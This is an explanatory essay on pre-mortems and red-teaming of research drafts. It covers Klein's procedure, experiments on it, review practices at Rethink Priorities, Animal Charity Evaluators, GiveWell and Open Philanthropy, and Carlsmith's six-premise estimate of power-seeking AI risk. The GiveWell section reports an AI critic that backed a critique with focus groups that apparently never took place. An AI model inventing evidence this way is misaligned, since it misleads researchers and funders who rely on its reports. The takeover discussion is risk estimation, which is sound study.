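# Red-teaming and pre-mortems of one's own research before publication

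## What the practice is, and what pre-mortems do

Red-teaming a piece of research means assigning people or AI models to find what is wrong with it. Researchers and research organisations do this to their own conclusions before they publish them or spend money based on them. The aim is to find a mistake while it is still easy to fix and before anyone else has relied on it.

Authors need the help because people tend to trust their own judgement too much. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) compared forecasts of the results of 100 research projects with the actual results. On average, the forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy. An author judging a finished draft knows more than these forecasters did, but also has months of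 work to defend, and so is probably overconfident too.

Colleagues could correct for this, but they often keep quiet. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) gives reluctance to speak up during planning as one reason so many projects fail. Patty McDermott (2023) describes how strong this reluctance is. Twenty years after sitting in one of Klein's project meetings as a new graduate, McDermott took a class he was teaching. Klein gave the class a plan to review, and McDermott noticed oddities in it but said nothing when he asked for comments, which turned out to be part of the lesson.

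Researchers use four methods to try to avoid these problems. In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities has done. In internal review, the author's colleagues critique a draft before release. In commissioned review, the critics are outsiders whom the author's organisation chooses and often pays, as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy did with its reports on broad questions such as when advanced AI will arrive. In an open contest, anyone can win a prize for sending in good criticism. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good), held one in 2022.

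Peer review differs from all four because the journal or press holds the power. It chooses the experts and can refuse to publish. When an organisation arranges its own criticism, it sets the terms and decides what to do with the feedback. It can get criticism of work no journal would consider, such as an internal report behind a grant decision, but nobody can make the author respond.

### Klein's procedure

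Klein designed the pre-mortem for the start of a project, when a team has a plan and has not yet carried it out. The session runs as follows:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.

2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Nobody debates whether it will fail.

3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down alone every reason they can think of for the failure. Klein is after the reasons that people would normally hold back as impolitic. At one very large company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

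4. The leader goes round the room, starting with the project manager. Each person reads out one reason that nobody has yet given, and the round continues until the group has recorded them all.

5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

A pre-mortem uses prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened. The leader asks what did go wrong, so people who voice doubts are doing the exercise. In an ordinary critique session, where the leader asks what might go wrong, they would be casting doubt on a plan that the boss likes. Participants in a pre-mortem also write down their answers alone first, which stops the early speakers from setting the topic for everyone else.

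Klein's best example comes from a project to give advanced computer algorithms to military planners of air campaigns. One team member, who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting, said in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would not easily fit on some of the laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run when users needed quick results. He thought the project was impractical unless someone found a way around this. The algorithm's developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Neither the problem nor the shortcut had come up at the kickoff meeting. The team switched to the shortcut, and Klein reports that the project went on to be highly successful.

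Klein also describes a pre-mortem on a research project, though it exposed a scheduling flaw. A senior executive suggested that the imagined failure happened because the team ran out of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time limits in the 90-minute kickoff, and the project manager changed the plan. Klein invented the method and picked these stories himself, so they show how a pre-mortem can work but give little evidence of how often it does.

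### Using it on a finished draft

Researchers can use the same procedure on a draft paper as on a plan, with small changes. By the drafting stage they have already made most of their choices, and "failure" means that a claim turns out to be false, or much broader than the evidence for it. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a version for judgements as well as plans, in which experts make a judgement, imagine that it has proved incorrect, individually list possible reasons, and then share them with the group.

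In this invented example, a research group has drafted a paper whose main claim is that after-school tutoring raises maths scores more per pound than smaller classes do. Everyone reads the draft. A colleague who did not write it opens the meeting by saying, "Two years on, this paper's main claim has been refuted. Why?" Four people write for ten minutes, and then each reads out one reason.

| Reason read out | What the lead author does with it |
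|---|---|
| Most of the tutoring effect came from one trial out of six, and in that trial the tutors wrote the test. | Recalculates the average without that trial. |
| The cost figure left out the volunteers' time. | Returns to the source and adds a wage for volunteers. |
| The tutoring trials enrolled struggling pupils, while the class-size trials covered everyone. | Compares similar pupils, or narrows the claim to struggling ones. |
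| A bigger trial came out and found nothing. | Asks what in the present evidence would have predicted that. If nobody can say, there is nothing to check. |

The last reason is weaker than the others because it only describes the failure as an outside event, which doesn't help improve the draft. A good chair would ask whoever gave it to look for the flaw in the paper that the bigger trial exposed.

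Timing is the main difficulty. The Alliance for Decision Education advises teams to hold a pre-mortem soon after outlining a project, because people facing a deadline tend to avoid hard truths. A research group that waits for a polished draft runs the exercise when its members least want to find problems. A better time is probably after the results are in and the group has written its main claim in a sentence, but before it drafts the full paper.

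### The 30% figure

Klein writes that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a single 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Jason Collins gives a more modest account of the study in *The premortem*. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

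The difference matters to someone checking a paper, because a group that would have listed ten possible flaws now lists thirteen, and all three extra ones could be worthless. Others have still repeated Klein's wording. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) cites both Klein and the 1989 study for a 30% gain in "the ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes", without mentioning that the gain was in the number of reasons.

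### Experiments on plans, teams and bets

Later researchers have tested pre-mortems, nearly always on plans. None of the experiments below tested whether running a pre-mortem on a research conclusion led to fewer errors in the published version.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) ran an early test, reported in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the five conditions included the pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The pre-mortem lowered students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list did. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose again, most in the pre-mortem group. Confidence ratings cannot show whether the repaired plans deserved that renewed confidence.

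*How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation by Gallop that led to a journal article in 2016, comes closer to measuring quality. According to Collins, it compared ordinary brainstorming with the pre-mortem, using 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Each team was trained in its technique and had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same project, adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique a team had used. A risk counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

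The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. Gallop had based the scenario on a real project that went wrong in ways its managers had missed, and the pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting those risks. This is the best evidence for the method, because those risks did materialise and so were worth worrying about. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because each list came from a team and the 101 people formed somewhere between 17 and 25 teams.

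A student of Veinott's at Michigan Technological University followed with three experiments. In the first, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure. When they used a pre-mortem instead of the standard military method of evaluating a plan, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise. This is some evidence that pre-mortems improve performance, at least in a physical task. In the second experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case. The two techniques did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, but they turned up different types of problem. In the third, with 82 people and an unfamiliar, complex plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons than the worst-case exercise. The results suggest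 that much of the benefit comes from making people think about failure at all, and that the pre-mortem's framing adds something on some tasks.

A lone author can probably get some of the benefit of a pre-mortem, but not the part that Klein's laptop story illustrates, where one person knew something the others did not. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a university's plan for handling a security breach. A pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task. The researchers then compared 43 students who did the pre-mortem alone or in groups. Groups did not differ significantly from individuals in how far their confidence fell or how well they felt they understood the plan, but with so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. In the Michigan experiment with 82 people, groups came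 up with more solutions than individuals.

Practitioners are more enthusiastic about pre-mortems than the experiments warrant. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 real pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Its reviewers said the technique greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks, but they were close to the people using it.

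Teams can also identify a problem in a pre-mortem and then fail to act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams with 68 members in total through pre-mortems early in a year-long project to build a video game. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Something similar could happen in academic research if co-authors agree that their paper claims too much but only add a paragraph of limitations.

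### Blaming the weather

The largest study is also the most critical of pre-mortems. For *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. They recruited 937 to predict NBA playoff results, 708 to make fantasy football predictions, 615 to pursue a health goal and 85 to solve anagrams. Everyone except the health group could earn money for a good outcome.

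Each participant set a prediction or a goal. Some then imagined that it had gone badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined that it had gone well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Everyone could then act on their prediction or goal, for instance by researching further or updating the prediction. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were.

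The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people doing it were more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues found that the pre-mortem magnified this tendency, which they call a self-serving attribution bias. They also found no difference between the conditions in what people did to improve their results.

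Some of that blame may have been accurate, since luck does affect who wins basketball games. But people were randomly assigned to the conditions, so luck played the same part in everyone's results, and those who imagined success were more ready to credit themselves. A stronger objection is that the study used a reduced version of Klein's exercise, in which people worked alone on their own bets and goals and had to give only two reasons. In a team, a colleague can name the error that the author would rather blame on the data. This favours doing pre-mortems with other people, though nobody has shown that groups remove the bias.

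The work appeared in the Academy of Management's proceedings as Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022), and Gandhi's 2025 CV lists a writing prize for it but no journal article or working paper. I would still give it more weight than the smaller studies because it was large and preregistered, and it looked at what people did next.

### What a drop in confidence is worth

Most of these experiments measured confidence, which should fall only when it is too high. A person is well calibrated when the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Suppose an author gives each of ten claims a 90% chance of being right, and seven are right. If a pre-mortem lowers every estimate to 70%, the author becomes better calibrated. If nine were right, the same drop makes a well-calibrated author underconfident.

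The Brier score puts numbers on this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better:

| | All claims at 90% | All claims at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Seven of ten claims true | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Nine of ten claims true | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Even in the favourable row, the author has learned nothing about which three claims are wrong. An author who kept the seven true claims at 90% and cut only the three false ones to 30% would score 0.034. Identifying the false claims is the valuable skill for someone about to publish, and an overall fall in confidence is not evidence of it.

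The fall may be partly mechanical. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who imagine or explain an outcome come to think it more likely, whether or not they have learned anything. The number of reasons they list also matters. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, Sanna and Schwarz (2004) had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. The effect depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely, which could be a problem for pre-mortems, where people list every reason they can think of.

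Pre-mortems are meant to do more than lower confidence, which other methods can do faster. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes an experiment in which two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials. Training can also lower confidence too far. In one programme, intelligence analysts were already underconfident on a two-option task at the start and were more so at the end.

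### Tests with language models

Researchers can easily score language models' forecasts against real outcomes, and two recent papers have tested something close to a pre-mortem this way. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) put 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024 to four models of that period, using 38 different prompts. Their "Premortem" prompt combined a pre-mortem with its opposite by telling the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had happened, then that it had not, and to explain each result before giving a probability.

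The prompt improved the Brier score by 0.008 over a plain request, a gain that was not statistically significant. Average scores were 0.21 to 0.23. The prompt also didn't make the models more cautious, since their forecasts were on average 15.4 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 under the plain request. These models are now well out of date, and a newer one might respond differently.

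In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can foresee where its own reasoning is open to dispute. They asked models to predict which factual questions their forecasts would depend on. Then they generated many forecasts of the same event and extracted the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. They pooled the two lists, grouped similar questions together, and calculated the percentage of groups that contained questions from both lists. This was 13.4% for 59 college basketball games, compared with 39.2% expected if the list labels were shuffled at random. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, it was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% expected. The Metaculus result pools questions from 11 prompts, only one of which was a pre-mortem, so the pre-mortem has no separate score.

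The models did better when they had a finished piece of reasoning to work from. For the basketball games, the questions that a model extracted from a single completed forecast overlapped with the full set by 18.8%, compared with 25.1% for a shuffle. The models still missed most of the points in dispute. Reber and colleagues worked only with forecasts and leave open how to do the same for a report, which has no single number that can be compared between two attempts. For an author, the nearest equivalent would be to have several people or models independently draw a conclusion from the same evidence, and then see where they disagree.

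## Finding errors in a draft: colleagues, paid critics and AI models

Colleagues give most drafts their first critical reading, since they know the subject and don't charge. An author who wants more criticism can pay strangers to look for errors or, more recently, give the draft to an AI model.

### Review by colleagues

The Global Health and Development team at Rethink Priorities has described its internal review in detail. In early 2023 the team had ten people, who mostly wrote short reports to help Open Philanthropy and other clients decide what to fund. According to Basnak, Gosnell and colleagues (2023), in *Our research process*, an average project takes about 60% of two researchers' time for five weeks. A typical one runs like this:

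- Week 1: The team works out which questions the answer will depend on, meets the client, holds a "premortem" and starts contacting experts.

- Weeks 2–3: Researchers read the literature and interview experts. A manager reviews the first draft, which then goes to the client for comment.

- Weeks 4–5: Researchers build quantitative models and write up the remaining uncertainties. The final draft goes through the manager and the client again.

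- Week 6 onwards: The team discusses how the project went and prepares the report for publication. Researchers check with the experts that the report represents their views accurately, and ask permission to quote them. The last round of internal review follows, and it is the most thorough.

The team's premortem differs from Klein's. Staff identify what will make the project hard to complete and agree on what to do about it. This helps them finish the report but doesn't ensure that it is correct. The timeline has no step where staff assume that the conclusion is false and try to explain why.

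The managers usually review a draft about two days before it is due, which leaves time to correct a calculation but probably not to redo a literature search. The client also receives the report before the most thorough review, which happens only if the team publishes. When Basnak and colleagues wrote, the team had published four reports and had 19 more that were finished but unpublished. A funder could have acted on any of those 19 without that review.

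In the comments, one of the team's researchers said that reviewers would probably notice a poor choice of interviewees only if they were well connected in the field. They would notice a missing study only if they already knew of it or strongly expected better evidence to exist. The researcher guessed that an audit lasting more than a few days would rarely change a report enough to be worth the time. That may be true of a five-week project, but Basnak and colleagues give no figures for how many errors the existing reviews catch.

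Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities for donors, introduced a more formal review plan. Staff had previously decided case by case who should review what, and often weren't sure when a project was ready to publish or whose decision that was. Under the plan, each project has a "primary critic", a colleague who follows it from start to finish, looks for flaws, suggests how to fix them and makes sure someone deals with them. A research editor handles structure and copyediting so the critic can concentrate on substance. The rest of the research team reads every project at least once, and larger projects also go to outside reviewers.

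Naming one primary critic is a sensible answer to the reluctance to speak up that McDermott described. Unlike one of several colleagues commenting on a draft, a primary critic can't assume that somebody else will insist on a correction, and nobody will think them rude for objecting. But a critic who has advised on a project for months may become attached to it too. Animal Charity Evaluators described the plan while still phasing it in, so the organization had no results to report.

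### Paying strangers to find errors

In 2020 the psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in a *Nature* column that scientists should recruit a red team when they set up a study, while they can still change the design. In *Successful test with ‘red team’ for criticism on research plan*, an article in his university's newspaper, Cursor, he compared this to software companies paying hackers who find bugs.

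Lakens and several colleagues then tried it on a finished study, because following a new one from the start would have taken too long. Nicholas Coles and his co-authors volunteered a manuscript they were ready to submit. They had studied whether smiling itself makes people happier, or whether people feel happier because someone has told them it will.

Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) explain the rules in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*. Twenty-two people answered a public call, and the organisers randomly selected five to cover five areas: emotion research, study design, statistics, reproducibility of the code, and a "wildcard" category. The critics had three weeks and full access to the data, materials and code. Each received $200 regardless of what they found. The organisers also gave money to charity for each distinct problem that a neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, accepted. They gave $100 for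 a major problem that might invalidate the paper's inferences, $20 for a minor problem in reproducing the computations, and $10 for a minor problem that was easy to fix.

The critics sent in 107 reports. Arslan accepted 18 distinct problems and judged five of them major:

- two limitations of the study's key manipulation that the authors had not known about

- a poorly designed and described power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs

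- a statistical test reported incorrectly in the supplementary materials

- missing information about the sample.

Cursor gives six critical errors, but five fits the $660 that the organisers donated. Five major errors at $100 each account for $500, which leaves $160 for 13 minor ones. Six would leave $60 for 12 minor ones, or $5 each, which is below the lowest rate.

Coles and his co-authors put off submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the problems. This is the best sign that the criticism was useful, since they had no obligation to accept the delay. Including the stipends, the exercise cost $1,660, or $332 for each major error. Arslan and the authors also spent time on 107 reports. Repeating a flawed study would usually cost far more.

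Still, this was one manuscript from unusually willing authors, and nobody gave the same draft to ordinary peer reviewers for comparison. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that the method can be used. The critics said the donations hardly motivated them and that they were happy to look for errors for a decent fee. The organisers had decided against offering co-authorship, because critics who stood to become authors would have had a reason not to report errors that could stop publication.

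One of the five was Tiago Lubiana, a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never been asked to review a paper and said he knew nothing about psychology. Lubiana (2020) recounts in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* that he mostly reviewed the code. He sent in 11 reports, and Arslan judged one major.

### GiveWell's AI critics

GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to global health programmes, so an error in its research can be expensive. In 2023 its staff red-teamed its four top charities. Clark (2025) reports in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* that they found four mistakes and ten areas needing more work. GiveWell thought these findings could lead it to redirect $5 million to $40 million of about $325 million in grants in 2024. But it doesn't have enough staff to examine everything it funds so closely.

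GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a cheaper alternative that staff tried between May and September 2025. For each of six areas, they had ChatGPT 5 Pro write a 15-to-20-page summary of the academic literature. They then gave a separate AI critic this summary, GiveWell's own report and internal documents. They prompted the critic to produce 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would matter, and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers read the output and decided which critiques to pursue.

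| Area | Critiques | Worth pursuing | New to GiveWell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | About 15 | 4 | 1 | Floods put sediment in water, which weakens chlorine. |
| Child malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 | Some children would have gained weight anyway. |
| Syphilis in pregnancy | About 15 | 3 | 2 | Where syphilis is rare, more of the positive tests are false. |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 | Local parasites may differ from the strain the vaccine targets. |
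| Seasonal malaria drugs | Not given | 3 | 0 | Families who get the drugs may use bed nets less. |
| Bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 | Better housing may explain some of the fall in deaths. |

The malnutrition critique found a real weakness in GiveWell's estimate of the effect on weight. Programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again at discharge. Some would have improved without treatment, so the weight gain overstates the programme's effect. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate, though its model also leaves out other benefits, such as those from antibiotics.

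According to the critique about bed nets, if families moved into houses that let in fewer mosquitoes, the houses may have saved some of the lives credited to nets. GiveWell found this plausible but not straightforward, because nets could work better or worse in good housing. The critique also prompted a wider worry about the age of the evidence. Of the 23 studies behind many of GiveWell's bed net figures, 18 predate 2000, and mosquitoes, houses and bedtimes have changed since.

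In the five areas with a count, 14 of about 85 critiques were worth pursuing, and six of those were new to GiveWell. Staff already knew about the other eight but had not included them in the documents they supplied, which suggests that the models could find real problems without being told about them.

GiveWell estimated that about 85% of the critiques were mistaken or unlikely to matter. Some criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use. Others estimated a fall in cost-effectiveness, such as 15–25%, with no sound basis. One made the reasonable point that free chlorine might discourage officials from building piped water systems, but supported it with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that appear never to have taken place.

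The human critics in the Red Team Challenge had a similar hit rate. Arslan accepted 18 problems from their 107 reports, or 17%. The comparison is rough because some reports may have been duplicates and Arslan accepted small fixes that GiveWell would have ignored. But a low hit rate seems normal when someone asks critics to report everything they can find.

GiveWell decided to use AI red-teaming selectively, mainly on topics it has studied less, and did not expect it to change grant decisions much. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, mostly spent sorting the critiques. When a commenter on GiveWell's forum post asked whether reading the literature would have been a better use of that time, an employee replied that they had not rigorously compared the two. The employee's impression was that the AI critic was worth using for syphilis and family planning but not for bed nets or vaccinations.

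The models in this trial are now more than a year old, so the 85% figure is probably too high for current models. By December 2025, GiveWell informally guessed that about 30% of critiques were relevant, up from 15%. The same employee expected that by the end of 2026, a first pass by an AI model would be worthwhile in almost all cases.

### Finding an error is easier than judging quality

Models do worse at judging how good a piece of research is. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

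Researchers outside that discussion scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance, allowing for the small number of pairs. Those two were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

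Some of the models' mistakes were crude. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers found the task hard too, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before their discussions. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers had been able to talk and revise their answers while the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

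Other work is more favorable to AI judges. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, but an average is less noisy than one person's scores and so is easier to match. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average, so the AI judges were probably a little worse than a person. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) warns that AI judges may reproduce the general pattern of human scores without reliably separating strong proposals from weak ones.

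A model that judges research poorly can still be a useful critic, because people can check the errors it claims to find. GiveWell's researchers spent about four minutes on each critique, so bad ones wasted little time, and one good one could justify an hour of checking. A funder who lets a model choose between two proposals can't check the choice in the same way. If the model is right 60% of the time, the funder gets the worse proposal 40% of the time and doesn't know which choices were wrong.

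People differ in the same way. Lubiana found a major problem in a psychology paper, but says he could not have taken part if the paid critics had been required to judge how significant the work was. According to Cursor, a major journal had considered the same study and found it not interesting enough.

Someone still has to judge which critiques matter. GiveWell found that its AI models did not help filter their own output. An author who uses a model should therefore expect to sort its critiques, and should not take its praise for a draft as evidence that the draft is good.

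### When critics share the author's assumptions

The main objection to internal review is that colleagues tend to share the author's beliefs. They have often read the same papers, and the organisation may have hired them partly because they think alike. They can therefore correct every calculation in a report without questioning its premise.

Rethink Priorities' team tries to deal with this during the research. When a topic is polarising, it interviews experts who disagree. This helps only if the researchers know which disagreements exist. The experts later check how the report presents their own views, but not whether its conclusion follows. In 2023 the team said it would like outside researchers to review its work in future.

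Animal Charity Evaluators already planned to use outside reviewers, and invited them to comment on anything as well as answer set questions. But it looked for volunteers through its own blog, whose readers probably care about animals and think well of the organisation. The primary critic also helps choose the reviewers, so how critical the reviews are depends a lot on whether that person picks people who are likely to object.

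The organisers of the Red Team Challenge drew critics at random from the volunteers in each area, paid them regardless of what they concluded, and had someone who hadn't written the paper decide which problems counted. People who volunteer to find errors in a psychology study may still have much in common, including a belief that psychology has many errors.

An AI model has no working relationship with the author to protect, and GiveWell prompted it to consider what objections people in the communities receiving aid would raise to a programme. But the model worked from GiveWell's documents and a summary of published studies. It could point out research that GiveWell had overlooked, as it did for syphilis, but was less likely to notice a mistake shared by the whole literature.

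## Paying outsiders to dispute the argument: Open Philanthropy's worldview reports

In 2020 and 2021 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, produced several long reports on how soon advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. It wanted them to help decide how much to spend on risks from AI, so a mistake could misdirect a lot of money. It asked outsiders to review the reports, and published many of the reviews along with the authors' replies. Four reports matter here:

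- Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated when AI will transform the economy, using the human brain as a guide to how much computing power this would take.

- Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" report estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, by 2036. He reasoned from how long people have been trying and how often comparable efforts succeed.

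- Davidson's explosive growth report considered whether AI could make the world economy grow by 30% a year, about ten times the current rate.

- Joe Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?" estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### What the reviewers did

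Carlsmith's reviewers read his report and filled in a form called *Alignment report reviewer questions*. They summarised the argument in their own words, said whether they found it clear and convincing, and gave rough probabilities for its main claims. Open Philanthropy told them it preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible". They emailed the form to a colleague of Carlsmith's, who would normally show it to him, but they could also give the colleague private comments. Carlsmith then wrote his replies in the completed forms.

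Asking critics to summarize an argument is an easy way to check that they have understood it. Carlsmith confirmed that the researcher Ben Garfinkel had understood his argument, which made Garfinkel's objections harder to dismiss. Garfinkel was unsure what "permanent disempowerment" of humanity meant, the very outcome Carlsmith was trying to predict. He asked whether it would cover the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains take over the economy. Carlsmith replied that it depended on whether the copies counted as human and how far people had intended the change.

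Davidson got reviews of his reports before releasing them. Hanson, an economist, dated his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* 9 December 2020, and Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts* page dates the report itself 25 March 2021. The review form invited reviewers to name major issues to address before publication. Davidson (2021) also mentions reviews of drafts in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, released in June 2021, and thanks several economists for comments.

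Carlsmith's report was public as a draft in April 2021, and he posted the first batch of reviews on 16 December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021). The reviews could still improve the next version, but for eight months people could cite his estimate without seeing what the reviewers thought of it. Cotra's report also went online as a draft, and Davidson still called it a draft in June 2021.

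### Six premises

Carlsmith was concerned with AI systems that beat the best humans at some important tasks, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He split the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. Timelines: by 2070, people can build such systems at a feasible cost.

2. Incentives: they have strong reasons to do so.

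3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power against their designers' wishes than ones that do but still look attractive to use.

4. High-impact failures: some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage.

5. Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.

6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe.

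His figures multiply to about 5%. His table lists twelve reviewers, including two he added in 2022 and 2023. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to over 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a median near 3%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with strong measured records of accurate prediction, answered almost the same questions. The figures below date from 2021 to 2023, and some of these people have probably changed their minds since.

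| | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Daniel Kokotajlo | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 30% | 77% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 15% | 75% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
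| Product of the six | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 65% | 1% |

Thorstad's figure is so low because of his estimates for two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's numbers for those two and his own for the other four, he would have reached 0.7%. No single premise accounts for the disagreement among the other reviewers. Their estimates ranged from 10% to over 99% for timelines and from 10% to 95% for high-impact failures. They mostly agreed on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe. One anonymous reviewer put it below 0.1%, but Carlsmith flags this in his table as a possible misreading.

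Two reviewers arrived at about 2% for nearly opposite reasons. The philosopher David Wallace gave only a 10% chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% and 10%, respectively. Evidence of rapid AI progress should therefore have alarmed Wallace far more than the engineer, which their overall estimates alone would not have revealed.

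### The multi-stage fallacy

Splitting an event into steps can make it look less likely than it is. If a disaster requires six steps, and each has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.95⁶, or 74%. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 80% for each step gets 26%. Forecasters may also forget to assume, when estimating a step, that the earlier ones have happened. For example, if AI systems have already done enormous damage while seeking power, people's control over them is evidently weak, so a complete loss of control is more likely than it seems today.

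Two reviewers noticed that the probabilities they gave the premises implied a lower overall risk than they would have estimated directly. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he attributed the difference partly to this fallacy. Garfinkel was surprised that his probabilities implied only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the number of steps might have biased him downwards, but he allowed that the argument might really need all of them.

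These gaps show that the two reviewers' estimates were inconsistent, but not which estimate was wrong, because a gut feeling about the overall probability can also be mistaken. The other reviewers' answers help little because nearly all of their overall figures match the product of their premise probabilities, which leaves no separate estimate to compare.

Soares objected that Carlsmith had split up the wrong outcome. Carlsmith listed what must go wrong for humanity to lose control, but one could instead list everything that must go right for humanity to keep it, and multiplying those probabilities would make catastrophe look more likely. Soares merged the later premises into one, giving 85% × 95% × 95%, or about 77%. Still, the fallacy can't explain much of the overall disagreement, because Garfinkel's two figures differed by a factor of about five, while Soares's estimate was nearly four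 million times Thorstad's.

Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he too suspected a downward bias, which may be part of why he had raised his own estimate to above 10% by May 2022. He announced the change in a one-line note in the report's abstract, without giving a reason. He can't have raised it to match the typical reviewer, whose estimate was below his original 5%, or the superforecasters, who answered a year later.

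### What $231,000 bought

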